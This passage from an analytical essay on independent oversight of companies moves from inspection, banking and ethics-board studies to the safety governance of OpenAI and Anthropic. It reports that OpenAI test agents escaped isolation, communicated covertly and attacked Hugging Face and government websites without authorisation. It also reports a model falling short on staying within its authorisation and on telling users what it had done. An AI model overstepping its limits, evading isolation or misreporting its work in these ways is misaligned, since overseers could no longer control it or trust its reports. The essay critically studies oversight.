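The agency chose whom to inspect at random, but the study fell short of a randomised experiment. The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw, so they built their comparison group from firms of the same kind in the same region. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip workplaces on their list. Levine (2012) told Congress that the analysis resembled that of a clinical trial, but the U.S. Department of Labor, in a review with the same title as the paper, classed the study as non-experimental and rated its evidence "moderate". The two groups had similar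 injury trends before the inspections, so it is fairly likely that the inspections caused at least part of the fall.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme with a known lottery, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had used to choose which workplaces to inspect among those with two to four times the national injury rate. The trial covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the philanthropic organisation that supported the research. Workplaces picked by the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over the next four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard.

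The effect of an actual inspection was probably larger than 3%. OSHA did not inspect about 20% of the workplaces that the lottery picked during those years, and correcting for this gives a reduction of 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. It also inspected 24% of the other workplaces within three years, which would hide some of the benefit. In a later paper on the programme, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so preventing one serious injury cost the agency between $1,400 and $4,250, depending on the estimate and not counting employers' costs.

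A different method also points to a benefit. OSHA targeted workplaces for inspection if their injury rate was above a cutoff, and workplaces just above it should be much like those just below. Li and Singleton (2017) compare the two groups in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* and estimate that an inspection prevented about 1.6 injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers, counting only those that kept people off work or restricted what they could do. The effect was clearest in manufacturing and less evident in health services, according to the Maxwell School's 2019 summary of the published paper. This may be because a missing saw guard is easier for an inspector to see than the harm nurses do to their backs when lifting patients.

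Inspections therefore seem to prevent some injuries, though estimates range from modest to substantial. But all these studies compare an inspection with no inspection. An OSHA inspector is independent, but she also has training, access to the workplace and legal authority. The studies can't separate the effect of her independence from the effects of these other advantages, so a company that hires a friendly consultant to inspect its factory can't assume it will get the same result.

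### Risk managers in banks

A bank's risk managers are a closer parallel to a safety team inside an AI company. They work for the bank, but their job is to restrain colleagues who make money by taking risks.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies organised their risk management, and built an index of its strength and independence at each bank. Banks that scored highly in 2006, before the financial crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008.

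Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) later extended the study, under the same title, to cover 1995 to 2010. Banks with a higher score in one period had lower tail risk, the danger of rare but very large losses, in the next. They also earned higher returns on their assets. During the crisis, banks that had scored well beforehand had fewer bad loans and better stock returns.

Nobody assigned these banks strong or weak risk managers at random, so both of the earlier problems arise. A bank that had already decided to avoid risky mortgages might have appointed a powerful risk manager to reassure its regulators. The manager would then get credit for a decision the bank made before the appointment. Reverse causation could also hide a real benefit if banks that planned to take more risk hired stronger risk managers to handle it.

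Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule out these explanations. They accounted for each bank's size, profitability, governance and chief executive's pay incentives, and for any influence of past risk on current controls. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes permanent differences such as a cautious tradition. These checks make the result more convincing, but they can't rule out every cause that changes over time. If a new chief executive strengthened risk management and also sold the riskiest loans, the effects of the two changes would be very hard to separate.

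The index also combines strength with independence. A risk manager may restrain traders because she is free to disagree with them, or because she has a large staff and good data. An AI company that copied only one of these features might not get the same benefit.

None of these studies tests independent directors on their own, so we can't tell from them how much outsiders on a board would reduce injuries or product recalls. A director who hears mainly from the chief executive, as OceanGate's did, has far less information than an auditor who measures emissions at a chimney.

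### A fake study and three ethics boards

In the United States, an ethics board, called an institutional review board, usually has to approve medical research on people before it begins. Most of these boards originally belonged to universities and hospitals, but independent boards, many of them commercial, later took on a larger role. An independent board is separate from the organisation whose research it reviews, but it also needs customers.

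Congress began to worry that researchers were choosing the quickest and cheapest boards. According to Medical Device Daily, a House committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to test the system undercover. Kutz, who led the GAO's special investigations, reported the results in *Human Subjects Research* (2009).

His team invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged licence, and a product to help women heal after surgery. The investigators wrote deliberately vague study plans, and the device resembled ones that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists as posing a significant risk. They sent the study to three independent boards.

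Two of the boards asked questions that the investigators lacked the expertise to answer. One wanted the results of animal tests mentioned in the application, and the other wanted a diagram of the surgical incisions. Staff at these boards later called the study "junk" and the riskiest they had seen.

The third board asked for simpler wording in the patients' consent form, then approved the study unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The board never saw the animal tests. The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had cleared the device, and the board didn't check this claim, though the FDA's public database would have shown no such clearance.

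The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* identifies this board as Coast IRB, a commercial company. Coast's chief executive said the board had discovered the fraud and met its duty to report it, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Congressional sting operation uncovered*. Coast was deliberately deceived, and none of the three boards questioned the forged licence. But the other two saw that the study was unsafe without realising it was fake.

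The investigators also set up a fake ethics board, with invented officials and a mailbox for an office, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. The federal health department listed the board in its public directory without checking that it existed. Three federal employees handled about 600 registrations and related applications a month, or roughly ten each per working day.

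Three boards are too few to show how common the problem was, and the investigators picked boards with relatively light paperwork. But even a minority of lenient reviewers can seriously weaken oversight if customers can choose among them. If each reviewer independently has a probability a of approving an unsafe project, a company that tries n reviewers will get at least one approval with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. If a is one in three, trying three reviewers gives a 70% chance of approval. If a is only 10%, trying five still gives a 41% chance.

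A weak review can also make a project look safer than it is. Representatives of one of the boards that rejected the study said the fake company had gained credibility from the federal approval number on its website. Patients, investors and regulators might likewise trust a product more because a reviewer had approved it, without knowing how little the reviewer had checked.

### Independence, expertise, access and enforcement

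Oversight can work because the overseer is independent of the company, understands the danger, can see the evidence, or can make the company act on it. The studies vary different combinations of these features.

| Evidence | Independence | Expertise | Access | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits | Increased | Much the same | The same | Same penalties for plants, stronger incentives for auditors |
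| Workplace inspections | Added | Added | Added | Added |
| Bank risk managers | Varied | Probably varied | Probably varied | Probably varied |
| Ethics boards | Similar | Probably varied | Same documents at first | Similar |

Gujarat provides the strongest evidence about independence. The same audit firms, with the same skills and much the same access, reported more honestly when plants no longer chose or paid them. Independence was not the only cause of the improvement. The bonus also contributed, as did the checks, since auditors may be lazy if nobody checks their work.

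The three ethics boards were about equally independent and received the same application, but two spotted the danger and one missed it. The difference probably came from expertise, effort or both. Independence removes a reason to approve something dangerous, but it doesn't help a reviewer recognise the danger.

None of the studies isolates the effect of overseers' access to information, though access clearly matters. California's regulators had the power to suspend Cruise's permits, but some of them did not see the most important part of the crash video. The Gujarat auditors could take their own measurements inside the chimney.

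Enforcement mattered in Gujarat even though the experiment didn't change the penalties for plants. Accurate reports reduced pollution mainly at the plants that could expect severe punishment. If the regulator had ignored the reports, the new system might have improved the data without making the water cleaner.

### What carries over to a small AI lab

The evidence gives little support to founders who object that their company is too small for outside oversight. The Gujarat plants were small or medium-sized, with reported investment of less than about $2 million each, and some of the Californian firms had as few as ten employees. Only the bank study was limited to large companies. Oversight also didn't noticeably hurt the Californian firms' business. It could be more disruptive for an AI lab, because a reviewer with a veto could hold up the lab's only product, whereas an inspector normally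 lets a factory keep running.

The lesson about who chooses and pays the reviewer probably applies best to AI. An AI lab that picks its own testers creates much the same conflict of interest as a Gujarati plant that picked its own auditor. A tester who wants to be hired again has a reason to describe an alarming result gently, and a lab that dislikes one firm's findings can hire another next time.

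Copying the Gujarat remedy in AI would be harder. The experiment had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year, but far fewer organisations can test whether an advanced model would help someone make biological weapons. New testers also need time to learn how a model works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where reviewers must learn a lot about each client. They also note that firms with few competitors have more reason to protect their reputations, but they think recent American experience shows that this isn't enough without a regulator.

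AI reviewers are in one way easier to check than factory auditors. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so an auditor and an engineering college checking the auditor's work can get different readings even if both are honest. Two testers can examine identical copies of a model, so large differences between their results would need an explanation.

But agreement between them would show only that they had run the test properly. Gujarat had a legal limit for particles, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a standard way to measure them, so its auditors mostly needed a reason to report what they could easily have measured. AI testers may not know what to measure, and they have no comparable limit on how much help a model may give someone planning an attack. Two honest testers could both run a test that misses the danger, or measure it correctly and disagree about whether it is acceptable.

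The harms that matter most in AI are also too rare for a similar study. Suppose a lab without oversight has a 1% chance of a severe incident each year, and oversight halves it to 0.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% standard, the number of years of experience needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly risks. This gives about 4,700 years of experience from labs with oversight and another 4,700 from labs without it, where one lab operating for one year counts as one. The 29 neolabs that The Economist counted would take more than 300 years to supply it. The federal inspection trial had 13,251 workplaces and a far more common kind of harm, and still narrowly missed the usual standard.

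Anyone who demands proof that oversight prevents AI disasters before adopting it, or proof that founders are safe without it, will therefore wait a very long time. Researchers can more realistically test the reviewers, much as the GAO did. They could secretly train a model to help with cyberattacks, give it to several testing organisations and see which ones notice. They could also check whether testers report the problem less clearly when the lab pays them. This experiment would measure expertise and independence separately, though it would cover only dangers that somebody already knows how to create.

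Even a good reviewer needs someone to act on the findings. In Gujarat, a regulator filled that role and could cut off a plant's electricity. Inkling's outside testers had no published right to delay its release, so even if they had found a serious problem, Thinking Machines would apparently still have decided whether to release it.

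## What did OpenAI's independent overseers achieve?

OpenAI gave its overseers power that Inkling's testers lacked. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit research laboratory. When it later added a business to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control of that business. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so neither investors nor founders could vote the directors out. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, and their duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most work) benefits all of humanity. None of the neolabs is known to have given outsiders this much formal power.

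### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and one of its founders, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the directors resigned. Investors also put heavy pressure on the board, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

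Before the board fired Altman, Ilya Sutskever, then a director and chief scientist, had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. But the board had not found a successor who could hold the company together. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She later testified that Altman had created "chaos" and sometimes deceived her, Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports. Even so, she wanted him to stay, pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that OpenAI would fall apart.

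A board has much less power than its legal rights suggest if it has no successor whom the staff will accept. Suppose the directors think the company will do 100 units of good under a trustworthy chief executive, 60 under the present one, and none if the staff walk out. They should dismiss him only if the chance that the staff will accept a trustworthy successor is above 60%, because otherwise dismissal would do no more good on average than keeping him. If the chance is 20%, they should keep him until they expect the company to do less than 20 units of good under him, and he can work this out as well as they can.

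The calculation changes if the directors think the company is so dangerous that its collapse would do good. But if OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft together, they would probably have carried on with much the same work.

### How much did safety have to do with it?

The board that took over commissioned an independent review. The reviewers concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal.

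At the 2026 jury trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose, several witnesses described a closer connection with safety. Former directors and an employee said they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes, according to Courthouse News. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the company releasing ChatGPT without communicating with it. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

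This testimony needs some caution because Musk owns a competitor, and Zilis works for another of his companies and has four children with him. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the jury had to decide whether OpenAI had wronged Musk, not why the board dismissed Altman.

The review and the witnesses may both be largely right. If directors rely on executives for their facts and stop believing the chief executive, they can no longer tell whether a model has passed its safety checks, even if they have no particular model in mind. Murati's story would be a reason both to distrust Altman and to worry about safety. But none of these witnesses is reported to have said that the board dismissed him to stop a specific dangerous release, so the episode is poor evidence about how a board would handle one.

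### The 2025 agreements

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. California and Delaware could have objected on behalf of the charity, and their attorneys general agreed not to in return for a set of conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most important ones:

- **Directors:** The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. It owned about 26% of the company, but this power comes from a special class of shares and doesn't depend on the size of its stake.
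- **Purpose:** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests at all, unlike the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation.
- **Releases:** The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company must also give the committee, by contract, an effective right of approval over its safety and security actions.
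- **The committee's chair:** Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board and not on the company's. He may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and must receive the information its directors get on AI safety.

Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the committee would have a "pretty active role" under the deal, but Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

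The weak point is that the two boards share most of their directors. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers who had criticised the restructuring, counted ten foundation directors, all of whom except Kolter were also directors of the company. If the foundation had to remove the company's board for neglecting safety, nine of its ten directors would be voting on their own seats. The campaign also found that six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including two who run financial companies that are large OpenAI customers.

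The committee has the same problem in a milder form. In November 2025, three of its four members, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Altman had left the committee the year before. Ellen Aprill, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the agreements protect the mission better than earlier proposals did, but says of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

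### From the advisory group to the committee

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers and wants to sell it. The internal Safety Advisory Group first recommends safeguards, and Altman or his designee approves the release. The decision then goes to the Safety and Security Committee, which can ask for more data, request a delay or require further safeguards before the model goes out.

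It has used some of these powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions before a final review had delayed models many other times. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which criticizes OpenAI on most points, rates the company as compliant with this condition.

This is the clearest known achievement of OpenAI's overseers. Its size is hard to judge because Kolter's reported testimony leaves out which models were late, by how long, and what OpenAI fixed in the meantime. The company also agreed each time, so nobody outside knows what would happen if it refused. The contract that gives the committee its right of approval is not public.

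Another limitation of the path is that the committee comes last and depends on tests that the company's staff designed, ran and summarised. It can send the advisory group back for more evidence, but only if it notices that something is missing. The memorandum's explicit power to halt also covers releases, but OpenAI's most serious known incident happened before any release.

### The Hugging Face attack

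In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. About 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain has assembled a timeline, mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures:

- **May:** The agents began to use an improvised message board. An OpenAI team noticed but did not understand its significance.
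- **27 June:** Staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
- **The following weekend:** The agents carried out more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

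OpenAI's staff made these decisions, and it isn't publicly known whether anybody told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

The power to halt releases didn't help here, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee's right of approval might have helped, since the memorandum covers model development as well as deployment. But that right could have prevented the attack only if someone had brought the committee the decision to restart the tests on 7 July, or if the committee had known enough to ask about it.

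### Who stopped training and held back Astra?

After the attack, OpenAI slowed down several times. In August it said that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, and it paused some training and testing until the work met stricter security rules. In September it paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

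On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. NPR attributes the delay to concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised. Neither account mentions the committee, although it has the power to halt releases.

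| Event in 2026 | Who visibly acted | The committee's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests continue, June and July | OpenAI staff | None known; it may not have been told |
| Investigation of the attack | The company | Oversight, according to OpenAI |
| August pause | The company | None known |
| Paul Christiano joins the foundation's board | The foundation | He became a member |
| September pause | The company | None known |
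| GPT-6.1 Astra held back | The company, after researchers raised concerns | None known |

OpenAI writes that "we paused" the work in September "at a real competitive cost", but it doesn't say whether "we" means Altman, the committee or both.

Management deserves some credit if it made these decisions alone, since stopping is the safety decision that founders can be trusted to make without permission. The decisions to resume work matter more for judging oversight. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. There is no public sign that the committee approved either decision.

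The committee could also have intervened over the rules themselves. OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework doesn't specify safeguards for a model that reaches a critical level, so OpenAI had intended to update it before any model did. On 1 September, OpenAI classed Astra as critical in hacking, with the update under way but unfinished. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was therefore improvising its safeguards when it needed them. The committee oversees safety processes, so it might have got the update made a year earlier by insisting on it, and it may have tried.

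### Who works for the overseers?

The agents in the July incident exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take one person almost five 40-hour weeks. The committee's members are part-time directors, so they can't do this kind of work themselves, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to deny that the foundation has a duty to oversee the company.

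The foundation could probably get more help if it asked. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs for free, and the foundation's board decides if the two disagree. But nearly everyone on that board also sits on the company's board.

Until the committee has its own analysts, it relies on the company's safety teams, which have been changing. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety. The EU code is meant to keep those two jobs separate at larger companies.

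In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), both sides agree that separate senior people now lead the work on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and OpenAI says they all report to Jain. The Financial Times also reported that three senior people concerned with safety, ethics and the future of AI had recently left (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

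Constantin thinks no single team now has a complete view of safety at OpenAI. OpenAI could answer that Jain does. This arrangement may work well inside the company, and specialists may do better work close to the researchers they advise. But it also lets one executive determine much of what the committee hears.

### A new director

The foundation strengthened its oversight in September by appointing Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded a nonprofit research centre and evaluated advanced models for the US government. Unlike the retired admiral on OceanGate's board, he is an expert in the risks that the company he oversees has to manage.

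Christiano is also willing to criticise OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that he does not think the company, or the industry in general, is on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI to an acceptable level. He puts that risk at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, and calls these figures rough statements of belief, not the output of a model.

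Christiano attends the company's board meetings as an observer without a vote, so he, like Kolter, is a director of only the foundation. This appears to satisfy the condition in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that at least two foundation directors stay off the company's board. California's version appears a little stricter because it refers to a "current" foundation director in addition to Kolter, which might mean someone who was already on the foundation's board in October 2025. A new director probably serves the condition's purpose at least as well.

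Christiano is also a senior adviser at the government's AI testing centre. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and from everything related to OpenAI. Because so few people are qualified, an overseer who hires one may take that person away from another overseer.

### Small powers and large ones

The committee's two delays met no resistance, while the dismissal of Altman nearly broke up the company. Delaying a model is much easier than dismissing a chief executive because nobody has to be replaced. Staff keep their jobs, investors lose only some time, and if the committee is wrong, the company can release the model a few weeks later. A young company that wants its overseers to act would benefit from giving them a limited power like this, since directors who can only dismiss the founder may reasonably decide to do nothing.

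But the committee's power to hold back a release depends on the foundation's power to have the chief executive removed. If Altman went ahead with a release that the committee had told him to hold back, the foundation could try to enforce its contract in court, but the model might be out before the court ruled. Otherwise it would have to replace the company's directors, who would then have to replace him. The foundation would need a successor the staff would work for and a public explanation they would believe, both of which the board lacked in 2023. Overseers can prepare both in advance, for example by agreeing on an interim chief executive and asking whether that person would serve.

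### Influence that outsiders can't see

OpenAI's defenders can reply that the committee may be doing far more than the public knows. In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later he testified about two formal delays, and without Musk's lawsuit the public might never have heard of them. Confidentiality may help the committee, since executives can give way more easily in private. The committee could also influence decisions without meeting, because managers who expect it to reject a model may hold the model back themselves. GPT-6.1 Astra could be an example.

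The reply is a good reason not to conclude too much from the committee's absence from news reports. Suppose an effective committee leaves no public trace of its part in 80% of decisions, and an ineffective one never leaves any. Someone who starts by thinking the two equally likely, and then sees one decision with no trace, should still give the committee a 44% chance of being effective (0.8 / 1.8). Five such decisions would lower this to about 25% if they were independent, but they aren't, because the same confidentiality covers them all.

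If the committee had influence in private, that influence should still have had visible results. The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence against such influence than any silence is. The tests continued between May and July, whatever the committee was doing in private. The committee may have been badly informed, which would be a fault in the arrangement rather than in the committee's members.

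Christiano himself writes that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify little at OpenAI so far. The memorandum requires the company to publish a report on its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the first report to explain when the committee has delayed a model, what staff support the committee has, and whether anyone told the committee that the agents were escaping.

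## What does Anthropic's gradual change of control show?

Anthropic's seven founders ran the company for more than two years before they gave power to an independent body, and that body's power has grown in stages since then. OpenAI, by contrast, began with an independent board and added a business later. Other start-ups could follow Anthropic's order more easily, because nearly all of them begin with their founders in control.

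### From founding to listing

- **February 2021:** Seven former OpenAI employees found Anthropic after disagreements about safety, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).
- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the same year it creates the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors.
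- **24 February 2026:** Anthropic rewrites the policy and drops its pledge to pause if it lacks adequate safeguards.
- **14 April 2026:** The trust's appointees become a majority of the board.
- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic lists its shares on the stock market. The trust can elect four of the seven directors, and a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

The trust gained its board majority ahead of schedule. Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the trust, says it was promised for September 2027. But the majority was fragile at first. Anthropic announced it when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, but didn't say which other directors it was counting. Kingston thinks one of them was probably Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. If so, the independent majority depended on a founder.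 Another of the trust's appointees, Jay Kreps, left on 22 May, leaving three directors on each side by Kingston's count.

The schedule was also slow given how fast Anthropic's models were improving. When the company had about 40 staff and had raised $704 million, it had neither a trust nor a published framework. By September 2026 it had about 5,300 staff. Anthropic's independent oversight mostly developed after the company was no longer small, so its record provides little evidence about how to oversee a lab with fifty people.

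### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's safety owner is its Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the officer six main duties:

1. Propose changes to the policy.
2. Approve relevant decisions to develop or release models.
3. Check that major contracts are consistent with the policy.
4. Oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources.
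5. Receive and deal with reports that someone has broken the policy.
6. Decide how to interpret the policy where it is unclear.

Both known holders of the post are co-founders. According to AI Productivity, Sam McCandlish held it until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over. NeuronFeed's *Jared Kaplan* still listed him in the post in June 2026. Neither website is a strong source, but there is no public sign of a successor.

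The policy does not say who the officer reports to. Kaplan presumably answers to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, although a co-founder is harder to overrule than an ordinary employee. According to Observer, Kaplan also oversees the development of Anthropic's main models, so he approves models he helped build. He has the knowledge and authority that make a founder useful as a safety owner, but also the conflict of interest that the EU code tries to prevent at larger companies.

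Most of the officer's power comes through Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They assess the dangers of its models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify them. Staff specialists draft each report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any releases or training that depend on it. They don't have to tell the board and the trust until afterwards.

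In an ordinary case, two co-founders decide and the independent overseers find out later. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree. The board could presumably overrule both, since it oversees the company, but the policy doesn't require the co-founders to consult it first. Kevin Frazier, a law specialist quoted by Stokel-Walker, could not recall an explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that leaves such decisions to the board.

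The policy gives the trust a veto over safety decisions in only one case. Anthropic may sometimes argue that a dangerous model adds little risk because competitors' models are already dangerous. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. The veto is sensible here because a company that wants to release a model can easily believe this argument. However, Amodei and Kaplan would normally be the first to judge whether the argument had played a major role.

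The trust also gained some influence over outside reviewers in April 2026. The policy requires an external review only if a Risk Report covers models that could automate AI research and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. But the trust can now ask for a review at other times. Anthropic still proposes the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company, but it needs the trust's approval to appoint them. This goes part of the way towards Gujarat's system of assigned auditors.

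Staff can report a breach of the policy to someone other than the officer, and a complaint about the officer's own conduct must reach at least one member of the board. The policy doesn't require that member to be independent, so it could be Dario or Daniela Amodei.

### Seven founders and one share

The founders' voting power comes from a single Class F share, which belongs to a company called Founder LLC. This share always carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the ordinary Class A shares carry the other 49.9%. According to Financial Express, each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it. The founders also own Class A shares, which give them some additional individual votes.

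This is stronger protection than ordinary supervoting shares, which lose some of their voting power whenever the company sells new shares. Anthropic could issue any number of new Class A shares and the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the votes. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports the prospectus's warning that these votes don't depend on the founders' economic stake.

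Power is less concentrated at Anthropic than at Thinking Machines, where Mira Murati reportedly has more board votes than all the other directors together. Dario Amodei would need three other founders to agree with him, so his sister's support alone would not be enough. But the seven founders have worked together for years and all gain if the company grows, so they could share a mistaken view of a model's safety.

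The founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge doesn't change the level of risk at which a release stops being profitable for them, but it makes their concern for other people count for more relative to their own profit. The founder in the earlier example would refuse the risky release if they minded a dollar of harm to strangers as much as losing about eight cents of their own money. After giving away 80% of the shares, they would refuse it if they minded that harm as much as losing about one and a half cents, unless they valued the charity's gains as highly as their own.

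### What the trust can do

The trust elects and removes the directors in its four board seats through its own special share, Class T, so the Class F share cannot be used to decide who holds those seats. The founders and the ordinary shareholders elect the other three directors, who will include both Amodeis.

| Decision | Who decides | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust hear of the Risk Report afterwards |
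| Going ahead mainly because competitors pose similar risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust must both approve |
| Changing the scaling policy | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | The board consults the trust |
| Choosing an external reviewer | The company | The trust must approve |
| Four board seats | The trust | The founders have no vote through Class F |
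| Three board seats | Shareholders | The founders can decide the result with Class F |

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to rely on its four directors to outvote the other three. If one of the four refused, the trustees could replace that director and the board could vote again. This would take longer than OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman. The delay might give everyone time to find a successor, but it would also give the founders time to organise against the dismissal.

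During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, several Anthropic investors asked the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The trust did not have a majority on the board at the time, so it could hardly have removed anyone. His answer would be harder to defend now that the trust has that power, at least on paper.

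The trust's members matter a great deal because it has so few. The plan is for five trustees, but Kingston counted only three in 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Kingston did not include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge whose appointment Anthropic (2026) had announced in January. If the trustees decide by majority, two out of three could change most of the board. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

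Kingston is particularly concerned that the trustees seem to know more about economics and foreign policy than about how people might lose control of AI. The blogger thezvi, who analysed the prospectus in detail, also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its first five trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. The trust may have become more independent of the founders while losing some of its ability to judge their technical claims.

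### Who can overrule the trust?

Fortune (2026) reports that before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust's power. Under the new structure, the founders and employees seem to have taken over much of this role. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, they can overrule the trust if they act together.

Employees other than the founders will receive Class E shares, which let them vote only on special matters. Their votes are almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes will therefore tend to have given up some personal gain, though the charities would still benefit from a higher share price.

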